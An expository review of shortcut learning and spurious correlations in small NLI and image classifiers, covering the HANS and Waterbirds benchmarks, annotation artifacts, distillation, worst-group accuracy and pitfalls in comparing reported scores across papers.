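# Shortcut learning in small language and vision models, and what distillation does to it

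## Shortcuts, small task models and distillation

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right answers on its training data by relying on a feature that has little to do with the task. The model keeps scoring well on new data that resemble the training data, but it fails when the feature no longer predicts the answer. The problem matters particularly for small models, which companies run on phones or on millions of messages a day. Engineers often make such models by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, and the small network may learn the large one's shortcuts too.

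*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies another. It correctly outputs "entailment" when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It still outputs "entailment" when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", because its rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. Similarly, a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds labels a duck on a lake correctly but labels a duck on grass a landbird, because its rule depends on the background.

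### Building HANS and Waterbirds

The sentence task, called natural language inference (NLI), is to decide whether a hypothesis must be true if a premise is. Much of the research uses MNLI (or MultiNLI), a corpus of roughly 400,000 crowdsourced sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89 per cent of the pairs it applies to. The exceptions are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests. In 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can get those right by learning a second crude rule, about negation, without giving up the first.

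Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs per template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that no model could reject a hypothesis for being absurd, and kept to verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". A model that always answers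 "entailment" scores 100 per cent on the half of the test where the rules are right and zero on the other half. Most of the models they tried came close to this pattern.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of a standard collection of bird photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. The water scenes show ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds and 95 per cent of landbirds appear on the matching background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background.

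| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023) lists the group sizes, but with both the bird names and the backgrounds swapped. Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, and the other three sizes can be matched to their groups from that and the 95 per cent rule. Classifying by background alone gives the right answer for 95 per cent of these images. It is right half the time in the validation and test sets, where Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water.

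An image or sentence pair is *aligned* if the shortcut gives the correct answer on it and *conflicting* if the shortcut gives the wrong one. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting training images.

### What makes a correlation spurious

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model has learned from such a link. Two networks trained on the same Waterbirds images are exposed to the same spurious correlation, but one may rely on it much more than the other.

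*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape and location each separate the two classes, and so does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Testing on similar pictures cannot show which rule a network has learned. A simple fully connected network used location and failed when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut because it processes every part of an image in the same way, so a network's design matters as well as its size.

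Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds, and a dataset of real photographs would reflect that. Others, called *dataset artifacts*, come from how people collected or labelled the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Word overlap in MNLI is probably an artifact too, since McCoy and colleagues suspect that crowdsourced NLI data in general contain few counterexamples.

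Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. That definition would be too broad here, because it includes correlations that predict dependably. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the moon, so one dependably predicts the other although neither causes the other (Bell and Wang, 2024, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*). Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, found in 126 papers, was that it does not generalise. Other objections were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is harmful (80) and that a human would not use it (53).

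Definitions also differ on how strong a spurious correlation can be. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class and appears under several labels. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a perfect correlation can also be spurious, which seems right. If every waterbird picture carried the signature and no landbird picture did, the correlation would be perfect but useless outside that dataset. It would also be the worst case for training, because no example would conflict with the shortcut.

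The same feature can be good evidence in one setting and a shortcut in another. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) points out that bird guides use habitat, along with shape, colour pattern and behaviour, to identify birds. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, greatly improved image classifiers by adding the time and place of each photo. Water behind a bird is therefore useful evidence in a birdwatcher's app, but a model that relies on it will fail at a rescue centre that photographs injured birds on a table. In medicine, X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest drain because they were taken after treatment had begun, and Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe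 how a network can learn to detect the drain. This shortcut is dangerous when the model has to find untreated patients, who don't yet have a drain, but the drain is a good clue for counting past cases in an archive.

The definition still holds in these cases, but "shortcut" has to describe a rule together with a use, so a claim that a model relies on one is incomplete unless it specifies the use. In Waterbirds the use is artificial. Its designers decided that background should carry no information, so a model loses points even if it gives habitat only the modest weight a birdwatcher would. The size of the loss matters more than whether there is one. People also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but their answers suffer far less than a model's when the surroundings are missing. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces another image benchmark,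 sets the threshold at the point where the background alone is enough to trigger a class with no such object in the picture.

Class imbalance and label noise often occur alongside shortcuts, but they are separate problems. Class imbalance means that some labels are rarer than others. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, but balancing the two classes while keeping the 95:5 split of backgrounds would not remove the shortcut. Label noise means that some labels are wrong. Waterbirds labels each bird by its species, and a network can learn the background rule even when every label is correct. Label noise becomes relevant only when the errors correlate with some feature and so create an artifact.

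Social bias overlaps more with shortcut learning. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, and a classifier that infers hair colour from gender has learned both a shortcut and a social bias. But the two can occur separately. A classifier that identifies a duck by its background has learned a shortcut that involves no social group. A lending model may reproduce a pattern of discrimination that persists wherever the bank operates. This pattern is objectionable, but it is not spurious in the sense used here because it remains predictive.

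### Small task models

The size of a neural network usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 12 million parameters, and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. Among language models, DistilBERT has 66 million and BERT-base, the model it was trained to imitate, has 110 million. General models, which serve many tasks, are much bigger. The larger versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, have over 400 million parameters, and large language models have billions or more. "Small" is therefore relative, since BERT-base is large compared with DistilBERT but small compared with the models that power chatbots.

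Hardly anyone trains a small task model from scratch. In *pretraining*, the network learns from a large general dataset. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia, and ResNet typically learns by sorting over a million ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. In *fine-tuning*, the engineer attaches a new output layer and continues training on the task itself, such as MNLI or Waterbirds. Plain training at this stage, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over the training set. Since 95 per cent of the Waterbirds images are aligned, the background rule gives an average error of 5 per cent, and the objective does not favour a rule about beaks and feet that would achieve the same error.

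This history makes small and large models hard to compare. A ResNet-18 and a large CLIP model differ in architecture and training data as well as parameter count. The ResNet was trained on a million labelled photographs, and CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned ones. If CLIP is better at recognising a duck on grass, its size is only one possible reason.

### Distillation step by step

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The large model is called the *teacher* and the small one the *student*. An ordinary label identifies only the correct class, but the teacher gives a probability to every class, including the wrong ones, and those probabilities carry information about how it generalises. In the paper's example, an image recogniser is very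 unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but much more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

The procedure starts with a trained teacher and a *transfer set*, the examples on which the student will imitate it. The transfer set can be the original training data or separate data, even without labels. For each example the teacher computes a raw score vᵢ, called a logit, for each class i, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

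pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

These probabilities are the *soft labels*. T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Suppose the teacher scores a sentence pair 4 for entailment, 2 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels at T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Soft labels at T = 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

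Raising the temperature keeps the classes in the same order but gives the two rejected classes enough probability to influence training, so the student learns that the teacher scored neutral well above contradiction.

The student then processes the same example, at the same temperature, and produces its own probabilities qᵢ. Training adjusts it to reduce a loss with two parts, which Lee and Lee write as

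loss = (1 − α) · cross-entropy + α · KL divergence

Cross-entropy is the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, computed at temperature 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The balance between the two is set by α, which lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the teacher has no effect, and the result is a *direct student*, a network of the same size and design trained on labels alone. At α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher. Lee and Lee try 0.5 and 1, with a temperature of 4. The gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues advise multiplying that part of the loss by T² to keep the balance steady when the temperature changes. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

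The two parts of the loss can push the student in opposite directions when an example conflicts with the shortcut. If the pair in the table has full word overlap but its true label is non-entailment, the cross-entropy term pushes the student away from the overlap rule and the KL term pushes it back toward the rule.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set, a smaller one trained alone made 146, and the same small network trained with soft labels made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone had none of the large one's safeguards against overfitting. In another test, they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they corrected its overall bias against answering "3". The teacher's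 soft labels for other digits had passed on much of what it had learned about threes. A student might similarly learn to handle waterbirds on land from a transfer set that has none, but digits share strokes with one another, and it is not clear that the same transfer would occur with birds and backgrounds.

Distillation can also take place earlier, during pretraining. DistilBERT learned to reproduce BERT's probabilities for hidden words in general text, and MiniLM, a family of small language models from Microsoft, learned to reproduce a teacher's internal attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. Researchers call this *task-agnostic* distillation. To make an NLI classifier, the small model is then fine-tuned on MNLI labels, without a teacher's probabilities for entailment. *Task-specific* distillation, the procedure described above, uses a teacher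 already trained on the final task. The two can be used in sequence, as when Lee and Lee start from a pretrained DistilBERT and distil into it from a BERT trained on MNLI. Only task-specific distillation can pass on a rule that the teacher learned from MNLI, so if a DistilBERT fine-tuned on labels fails on HANS, its failure is not evidence for or against a teacher passing on the overlap rule.

Theory does not settle how a model's size affects its reliance on shortcuts. Some methods for finding shortcuts use a deliberately small network as the detector, on the assumption that it will learn the easy features first. But *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that a network with spare parameters can follow the shortcut on most of the data and memorise the exceptions. Experiments therefore need to test whether small task models rely on shortcuts more than large general models do and, if so, whether their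 size is the reason. They also need to test whether a student trained with a teacher relies on shortcuts less than the same network trained on the labels alone.

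## Telling shortcut use from inability

A model that fails a challenge set may have learned the task but still follow the shortcut when the two conflict, or it may never have learned the task. Both are plausible for a small network, and they need different remedies. Better training data can change which feature a capable model relies on, but a network that cannot tell a duck from a sparrow will fail whatever background the bird appears against.

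The scores below are invented. An experimenter cuts 200 birds out of photos, half of them waterbirds, and pastes each one onto a matching background, a conflicting background and plain grey.

| Accuracy (%) | Matching | Conflicting | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 98 | 50 | 90 |
| Classifier B | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Classifier C | 97 | 3 | 50 |

Classifiers A and B tie on the conflicting images, which serve as the challenge set. A recognises 90 per cent of the birds when there is no scenery, so most of its errors on conflicting images come from the background. B is guessing. Classifier C cannot tell the birds apart either, but it has learned the background rule, so shortcut use and inability can occur in the same model. C's score of 3 per cent on the conflicting images is evidence of a rule, since guessing would get half of them right, but a score near 50 per cent is much less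 informative.

*ExMap* (2024), which introduces a method for finding shortcuts from heatmaps, includes a copy of the Waterbirds test set with the backgrounds removed, a real counterpart to the grey column. A good score on these images shows ability, but a poor score is harder to interpret because a network that has never seen a bird without scenery may fail for that reason alone.

### Retraining as a test of ability

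Another way to test ability is to train a model on the hard cases and see whether it learns them. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs, built from the HANS templates, to the MNLI training data. Three of their four models then did very well on HANS. The fourth, the Decomposable Attention model, ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge paid the actor". It still failed on the templates where order matters, and more data would not have helped.

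BERT's original failure on HANS looks more like a preference for the shortcut than an inability. It got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right, but Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained model handles subject–verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. After the extra training, BERT did well on HANS.

A model that succeeds after retraining may have learned only the templates, so McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the extra data and tested on those. BERT did well on withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But when they withheld the passive sentences that do entail their hypothesis, BERT got none of them right. Every passive in the extra data was a non-entailment, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, labeling all passives as non-entailments.

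A low score on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a low score on HANS, because PAWS is harder to learn. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned pretrained models directly on about 12,000 training examples from each set. All the models quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but struggled to reach 90 per cent on PAWS, where the sentences are about twice as long.

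The pattern of errors also helps distinguish shortcut use from inability. McCoy and colleagues' crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent on HANS, with 75 per cent on the entailment half and 77 per cent on the non-entailment half. The sentences are hard for people, but both halves are about equally hard. The models were nearly perfect on the entailment half and mostly below 10 per cent on the other, a gap that difficulty alone would not produce.

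### Worst groups and averages

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group when examples are grouped by label and shortcut feature. Lee and Lee report the results of a plainly trained ResNet-18 on the four Waterbirds groups. The table below corrects their swapped group names and adds the number of test images in each group, taken from *ExMap*.

| | Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
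|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 98.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 33.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 94.4 |

The average that Lee and Lee report for this model, 75.0 per cent, supports the correction. Weighting the accuracies by the test counts gives that figure with the names corrected, but 67.2 per cent with the names as printed.

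The same four accuracies give a very different average when the weights are the training counts:

(3,498 × 98.2 + 184 × 58.0 + 56 × 33.8 + 1,057 × 94.4) / 4,795 = 95.1

The unweighted mean is 71.1 per cent and the worst group is at 33.8. The weighted mean of 95.1 almost completely hides this failure, because the two conflicting groups make up only 5 per cent of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues report averages weighted this way, and so does *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022). Comparing averages from different papers can therefore be misleading. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues averaged 97.3 per cent, which looks 22 points better than Lee and Lee's ResNet-18 at 75.0. With the same weights, the difference is about 2 points.

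Worst-group accuracy shows that the network fails, but not why. The background is wrong for the bird in both conflicting groups, yet accuracy is 24 points lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on water. Waterbirds are the rarer class and may be harder to recognise, and the network was trained on only 56 images of them on land. Comparing the same kind of bird across backgrounds partly controls for these differences. Accuracy falls by 40 points for landbirds and 61 for waterbirds when the background conflicts, and these drops estimate the background's effect better than the worst-group accuracy of 33.8% does.

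Lee and Lee also trained the same ResNet-18 with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 81.1 per cent, so most of the original failure came from shortcut use, not inability. The result for their DistilBERT is less clear. On MultiNLI, with groups based on whether negation words are present, its worst-group accuracy was 14.1 per cent with plain training and 47.5 with group DRO. But its average accuracy was 50.7 per cent both times, compared with 82.5 for the BERT of Sagawa and colleagues. Negation, or the imbalance between groups, accounts for some of the low worst-group accuracy, but the model also got about half of all pairs wrong, so it had largely failed to learn the task.

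Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistic:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | plain model) ]

The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages use of the shortcut. A high K means that this makes the worst group much easier to predict, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, an image benchmark that researchers also use to study spurious correlations. The best method in the comparison reached only 37.8 per cent on the worst group of NICO++, so the benchmark is hard, but apparently not because of its spurious correlation.

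This helps to explain why method rankings differ between benchmarks. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. K also has limits, since it requires accurate labels for the shortcut feature and depends on the model. They calculated it with ResNet-50 and BERT. For a smaller network, the same correlation might be easier or harder to learn than the task.

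### The spurious gap and the HANS floor

The spurious gap is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on the challenge set or the worst group. It is meant to account for some models being better at everything, but it can change even when a model's behaviour on the challenge set stays the same. Tu and colleagues list two networks trained on MNLI without pretraining. One has BERT's architecture with random starting weights, and the other is ESIM, an older design.

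| | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 18.0 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 29.0 |

ESIM's gap is 11 points wider, and almost all of the increase comes from its better score on MNLI. ESIM may just be better at the ordinary pairs, so the wider gap doesn't show that it relies more on word overlap. A gap can also shrink because a model has become worse. A model that picks one of the three MNLI labels at random gets 33 per cent on MNLI and 50 per cent on HANS, where neutral and contradiction count as one answer, so its gap is negative. Some work on compressed BERT models uses a ratio instead of a difference, but a ratio also has to be reported with both of its components.

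The two HANS scores are also uninformative because models that behave very differently can get the same overall score. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50 per cent, as does one that guesses at random, so 50 per cent is a practical floor. A model that follows the overlap rule almost without exception can score 51 per cent by getting every entailment right and 2 per cent of the non-entailments. A model that barely follows any rule can also score 51 per cent, by getting 60 per cent of one half right and 42 per cent of the other.

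Small differences near the floor are also not enough to rank models. Each of the 30 templates supplies 3.3 per cent of the test, so getting a third of the pairs from a single hard template right adds about a point. BERT scored 39 per cent on the template that pairs the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", which added 1.3 points to its total. If a small model scores 50.5 and a large one 51.5, the difference may come from one sentence pattern. McCoy and colleagues report accuracy on each half separately, which is far more useful.

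### Partial inputs, flips and occlusion

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without its premise. Nobody can judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis without reading the premise, so accuracy well above chance means the hypotheses contain clues to the labels. McCoy and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found such clues in NLI datasets. For example, hypotheses containing "never" or "nothing" are often contradictions.

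A hypothesis-only baseline can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but it does not show whether a classifier that reads both sentences uses it. It also misses any shortcut that depends on the relation between the two sentences, such as the word-overlap rule.

A correlation in the data is also harmless if the model cannot detect the correlated feature. Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animal and plant photographs in which the class correlates with whether the photograph was taken in Asia or Europe. A simple classifier on top of pretrained features did well on the task but could not identify the region better than chance, so the correlation offered no usable shortcut.

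The *flip test* measures shortcut use directly. The experimenter changes only the shortcut feature, keeps the correct answer the same, and records how the model's output changes. For Waterbirds, this would mean pasting the same bird onto the other background. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test of this kind for NLI, which appended "and true is true" to the hypothesis. This lowers word overlap but does not affect whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

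The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Classifier B in the invented example might change its answer often when the background changes, but about as many of its answers would become right as wrong. The useful figure is the share of birds whose classification goes from right to wrong when the background stops matching, minus the share whose classification goes from wrong to right. This equals matching accuracy minus conflicting accuracy, which is 48 points for A, 1 for B and 94 for C. The figure separates B from the other two, but comparing the abilities of A and C requires the grey images.

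It also assumes that the edit changes nothing else. Adding "and true is true" makes a sentence longer and stranger, and a model might react to either. Some experimenters avoid this problem by planting an artificial feature in the training data that they can later change without altering anything else.

An *occlusion map* shows which parts of an image affect the output. The experimenter covers one patch at a time, usually with a grey square, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If covering the lake lowers the probability of "waterbird" more than covering the bird does, the network probably relies on the lake. A larger drop from covering the bird is weaker evidence that the network relies on the bird, because the lake fills much of the picture. Covering one patch of the lake leaves plenty of water visible, so the probability may hardly change even if the network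 ignores the bird. The map also locates the evidence without identifying it, and occlusion can't test for word overlap, which has no location to cover.

Heatmaps may be more reliable collectively than individually. *ExMap* clusters a classifier's heatmaps and uses the clusters in place of the true group labels when retraining the network's last layer. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group to about 92.5 per cent, as high as retraining with the true labels. The clusters must have captured something about the groups, but this does not make any single heatmap reliable.

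### Random seeds and validation sets

A training run's random seed determines such things as the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on MNLI and 3.4 points on HANS. Many different rules fit the ordinary data about equally well, so runs with nearly the same MNLI score can differ widely on the exceptions. With a standard deviation of 3.4, two runs of the same model would typically differ by about 5 points on HANS, so a difference of that size between a small model and a large one means little if each was trained once.

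Lee and Lee averaged three runs of their ResNet-18 and report a spread of 3.6 points in worst-group accuracy and 1.1 in average accuracy. Seeds can also change which group is worst. For one of their distilled students, averaging the lowest group accuracy from each run gives 87.5, while averaging each group over the runs and then taking the lowest gives 88.3. Small groups also add sampling error. At 33.8 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 1.9 points on the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, and 4.1 points on the 133 in the validation set.

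Training settings can matter far more than seeds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in three ways, all of them plain training.

| | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 passes through the data | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 |

The average score changes by 3.5 points and the worst group's score by 53. If these had been three networks of different sizes, size would have appeared to have a strong effect.

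Engineers normally choose settings by accuracy on a held-out validation set. An ordinary validation set contains the same shortcut as the training data, so it gives little guidance on which settings reduce shortcut use. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. They concluded that ordinary validation accuracy is not enough for choosing a robust model.

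The Waterbirds validation set has the opposite problem. Its backgrounds are balanced, and researchers commonly keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on it. Choosing a model this way uses information about the shortcut, even if training did not. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to make comparisons between methods more stable, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier on a skewed one. If its 1,199 images had the training set's proportions, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land, and each would change that group's accuracy by 7 points.

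Group labels are valuable even when they are used only to choose a method's settings. The method in *Just Train Twice* (2021) needs no group labels for training, but *ExMap* notes that the method originally used them for validation. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) found that changing two settings of another method, Learning to Split, moved worst-group performance on Waterbirds by as much as 7 points in either direction. In Lee and Lee's distillation method, one setting controls the extra weight on images that a plainly trained network gets wrong. Raising it from 5 to 50 lifted worst-group accuracy from 76.6 to 87.5 per cent, and they needed validation images with background labels to find the right value. If a distilled student's settings are tuned this way and the direct student's are not, the difference between the two students is partly due to the tuning.

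## Word-overlap and other shortcuts in small language models

Most of the known shortcuts in NLI come from the way crowdworkers wrote the sentences. SNLI, the corpus that MNLI expanded on, used photo captions as premises. Each worker read a caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers had fallen into writing habits, each associated with one label.

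For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added something the caption left open, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they often used a negation or wrote that people who were busy in the caption were sleeping. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI.

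Word overlap probably has a similar origin, since deleting words from the premise is a quick way to write a true hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. Because the three labels are about equally common, the overlap rule is right about 96 per cent of the time when it applies. Workers who keep an unbroken run of words or a whole clause also produce examples that support the two narrower rules HANS tests. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 1,274 pairs that fit the unbroken-run (subsequence) rule and 72 that contradict it, and 1,004 and 58 for the whole-clause (constituent) rule. Each narrow rule is therefore right about 95 per cent of the time in MNLI, more often than the broad overlap rule is in that dataset.

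Fact checking can have the same problem, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. If annotators write false claims by negating true ones, a classifier can learn to reject any claim containing "not" without using the evidence.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0 per cent right on SNLI and 53.9 per cent on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label gets about 35 per cent. The classifier must have combined many clues, because none of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in MNLI occurs in more than 7.6 per cent of contradictions.

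Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. On six, the classifier beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI (69.0 per cent accuracy) and MNLI (55.5 per cent), the only two datasets whose hypotheses were written by crowdworkers. The classifier did no better than the baseline on SICK, whose designers generated the sentences by rule and asked people only to label them.

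Such clues can also come from sources other than crowdworkers' habits. On a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from older linguistic annotations, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6 per cent, while the best published system, which used both sentences, had scored 80.6. A hypothesis-only classifier can also miss shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation and word overlap highly predictive in SICK.

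To find out whether full NLI models use the clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an Easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. They tested three models that had no large-scale pretraining. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, later reported Hard scores for two sizes of BERT.

| | MNLI (%) | MNLI Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
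|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72.0 | 55.8 | 16 |
| ESIM | 74.1 | 59.3 | 15 |
| DIIN | 77.0 | 64.1 | 13 |
| BERT-tiny (4 million parameters) | 66.9 | 46.7 | 20 |
| BERT-base (110 million) | 84.5 | 77.0 | 8 |

The two BERTs are fairly comparable, because both were pretrained and Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same data. The small one loses more than twice as much. Part of each drop may be due to difficulty, but the Hard subset also has its own artifact. Filtering removes many contradictions that contain "no", so the word is now associated with the other labels. A model that gives "no" even a reasonable weight as a sign of contradiction will lose points there.

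### The original HANS results

The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI represent sentences differently. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree, and BERT uses attention over the whole pair. All four scored at least 93 per cent on HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. On the pairs where the rules fail, they scored as follows.

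| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Three linguists who labelled a sample of the test averaged 97 per cent accuracy, so the sentences have clear answers. SPINN is the weakest of the four models on MNLI but does better than ESIM on all three rules. McCoy and colleagues take this to suggest that MNLI contains some evidence against the rules that a suitably designed model can learn from.

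BERT's 16 per cent on the constituent rule comes mostly from one sentence pattern. BERT correctly rejected about half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", but none when the hypothesis was the other clause. BERT was the only pretrained model of the four, so its better results could come from its design, its size or its pretraining.

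### HANS accuracy by model size

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned six sizes of BERT on MNLI, once with a widely used training program from Hugging Face and once with their own. The MNLI column below comes from the Hugging Face runs.

| | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS, Hugging Face program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
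| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |

Between 4 and 42 million parameters, accuracy on MNLI rises by 15 points while accuracy on HANS stays near 50 per cent. HANS scores improve in larger models, but the score for the same BERT-base architecture differs by 15 points depending on the training program. Bhargava and colleagues note that other papers report HANS scores from 50.0 to 62.5 per cent for BERT-base. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) documents large differences on HANS even among models with similar MNLI scores.

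Comparisons within one column are therefore nearly like for like, although the four smallest BERTs come from a later release than the other two. Comparing a small model's score from one paper with a large model's from another is much riskier. BERT-large beats BERT-base within each set-up, by 18 and 9 points in the two columns and by 9 points in Tu and colleagues' experiments (71.4 against 62.5 per cent).

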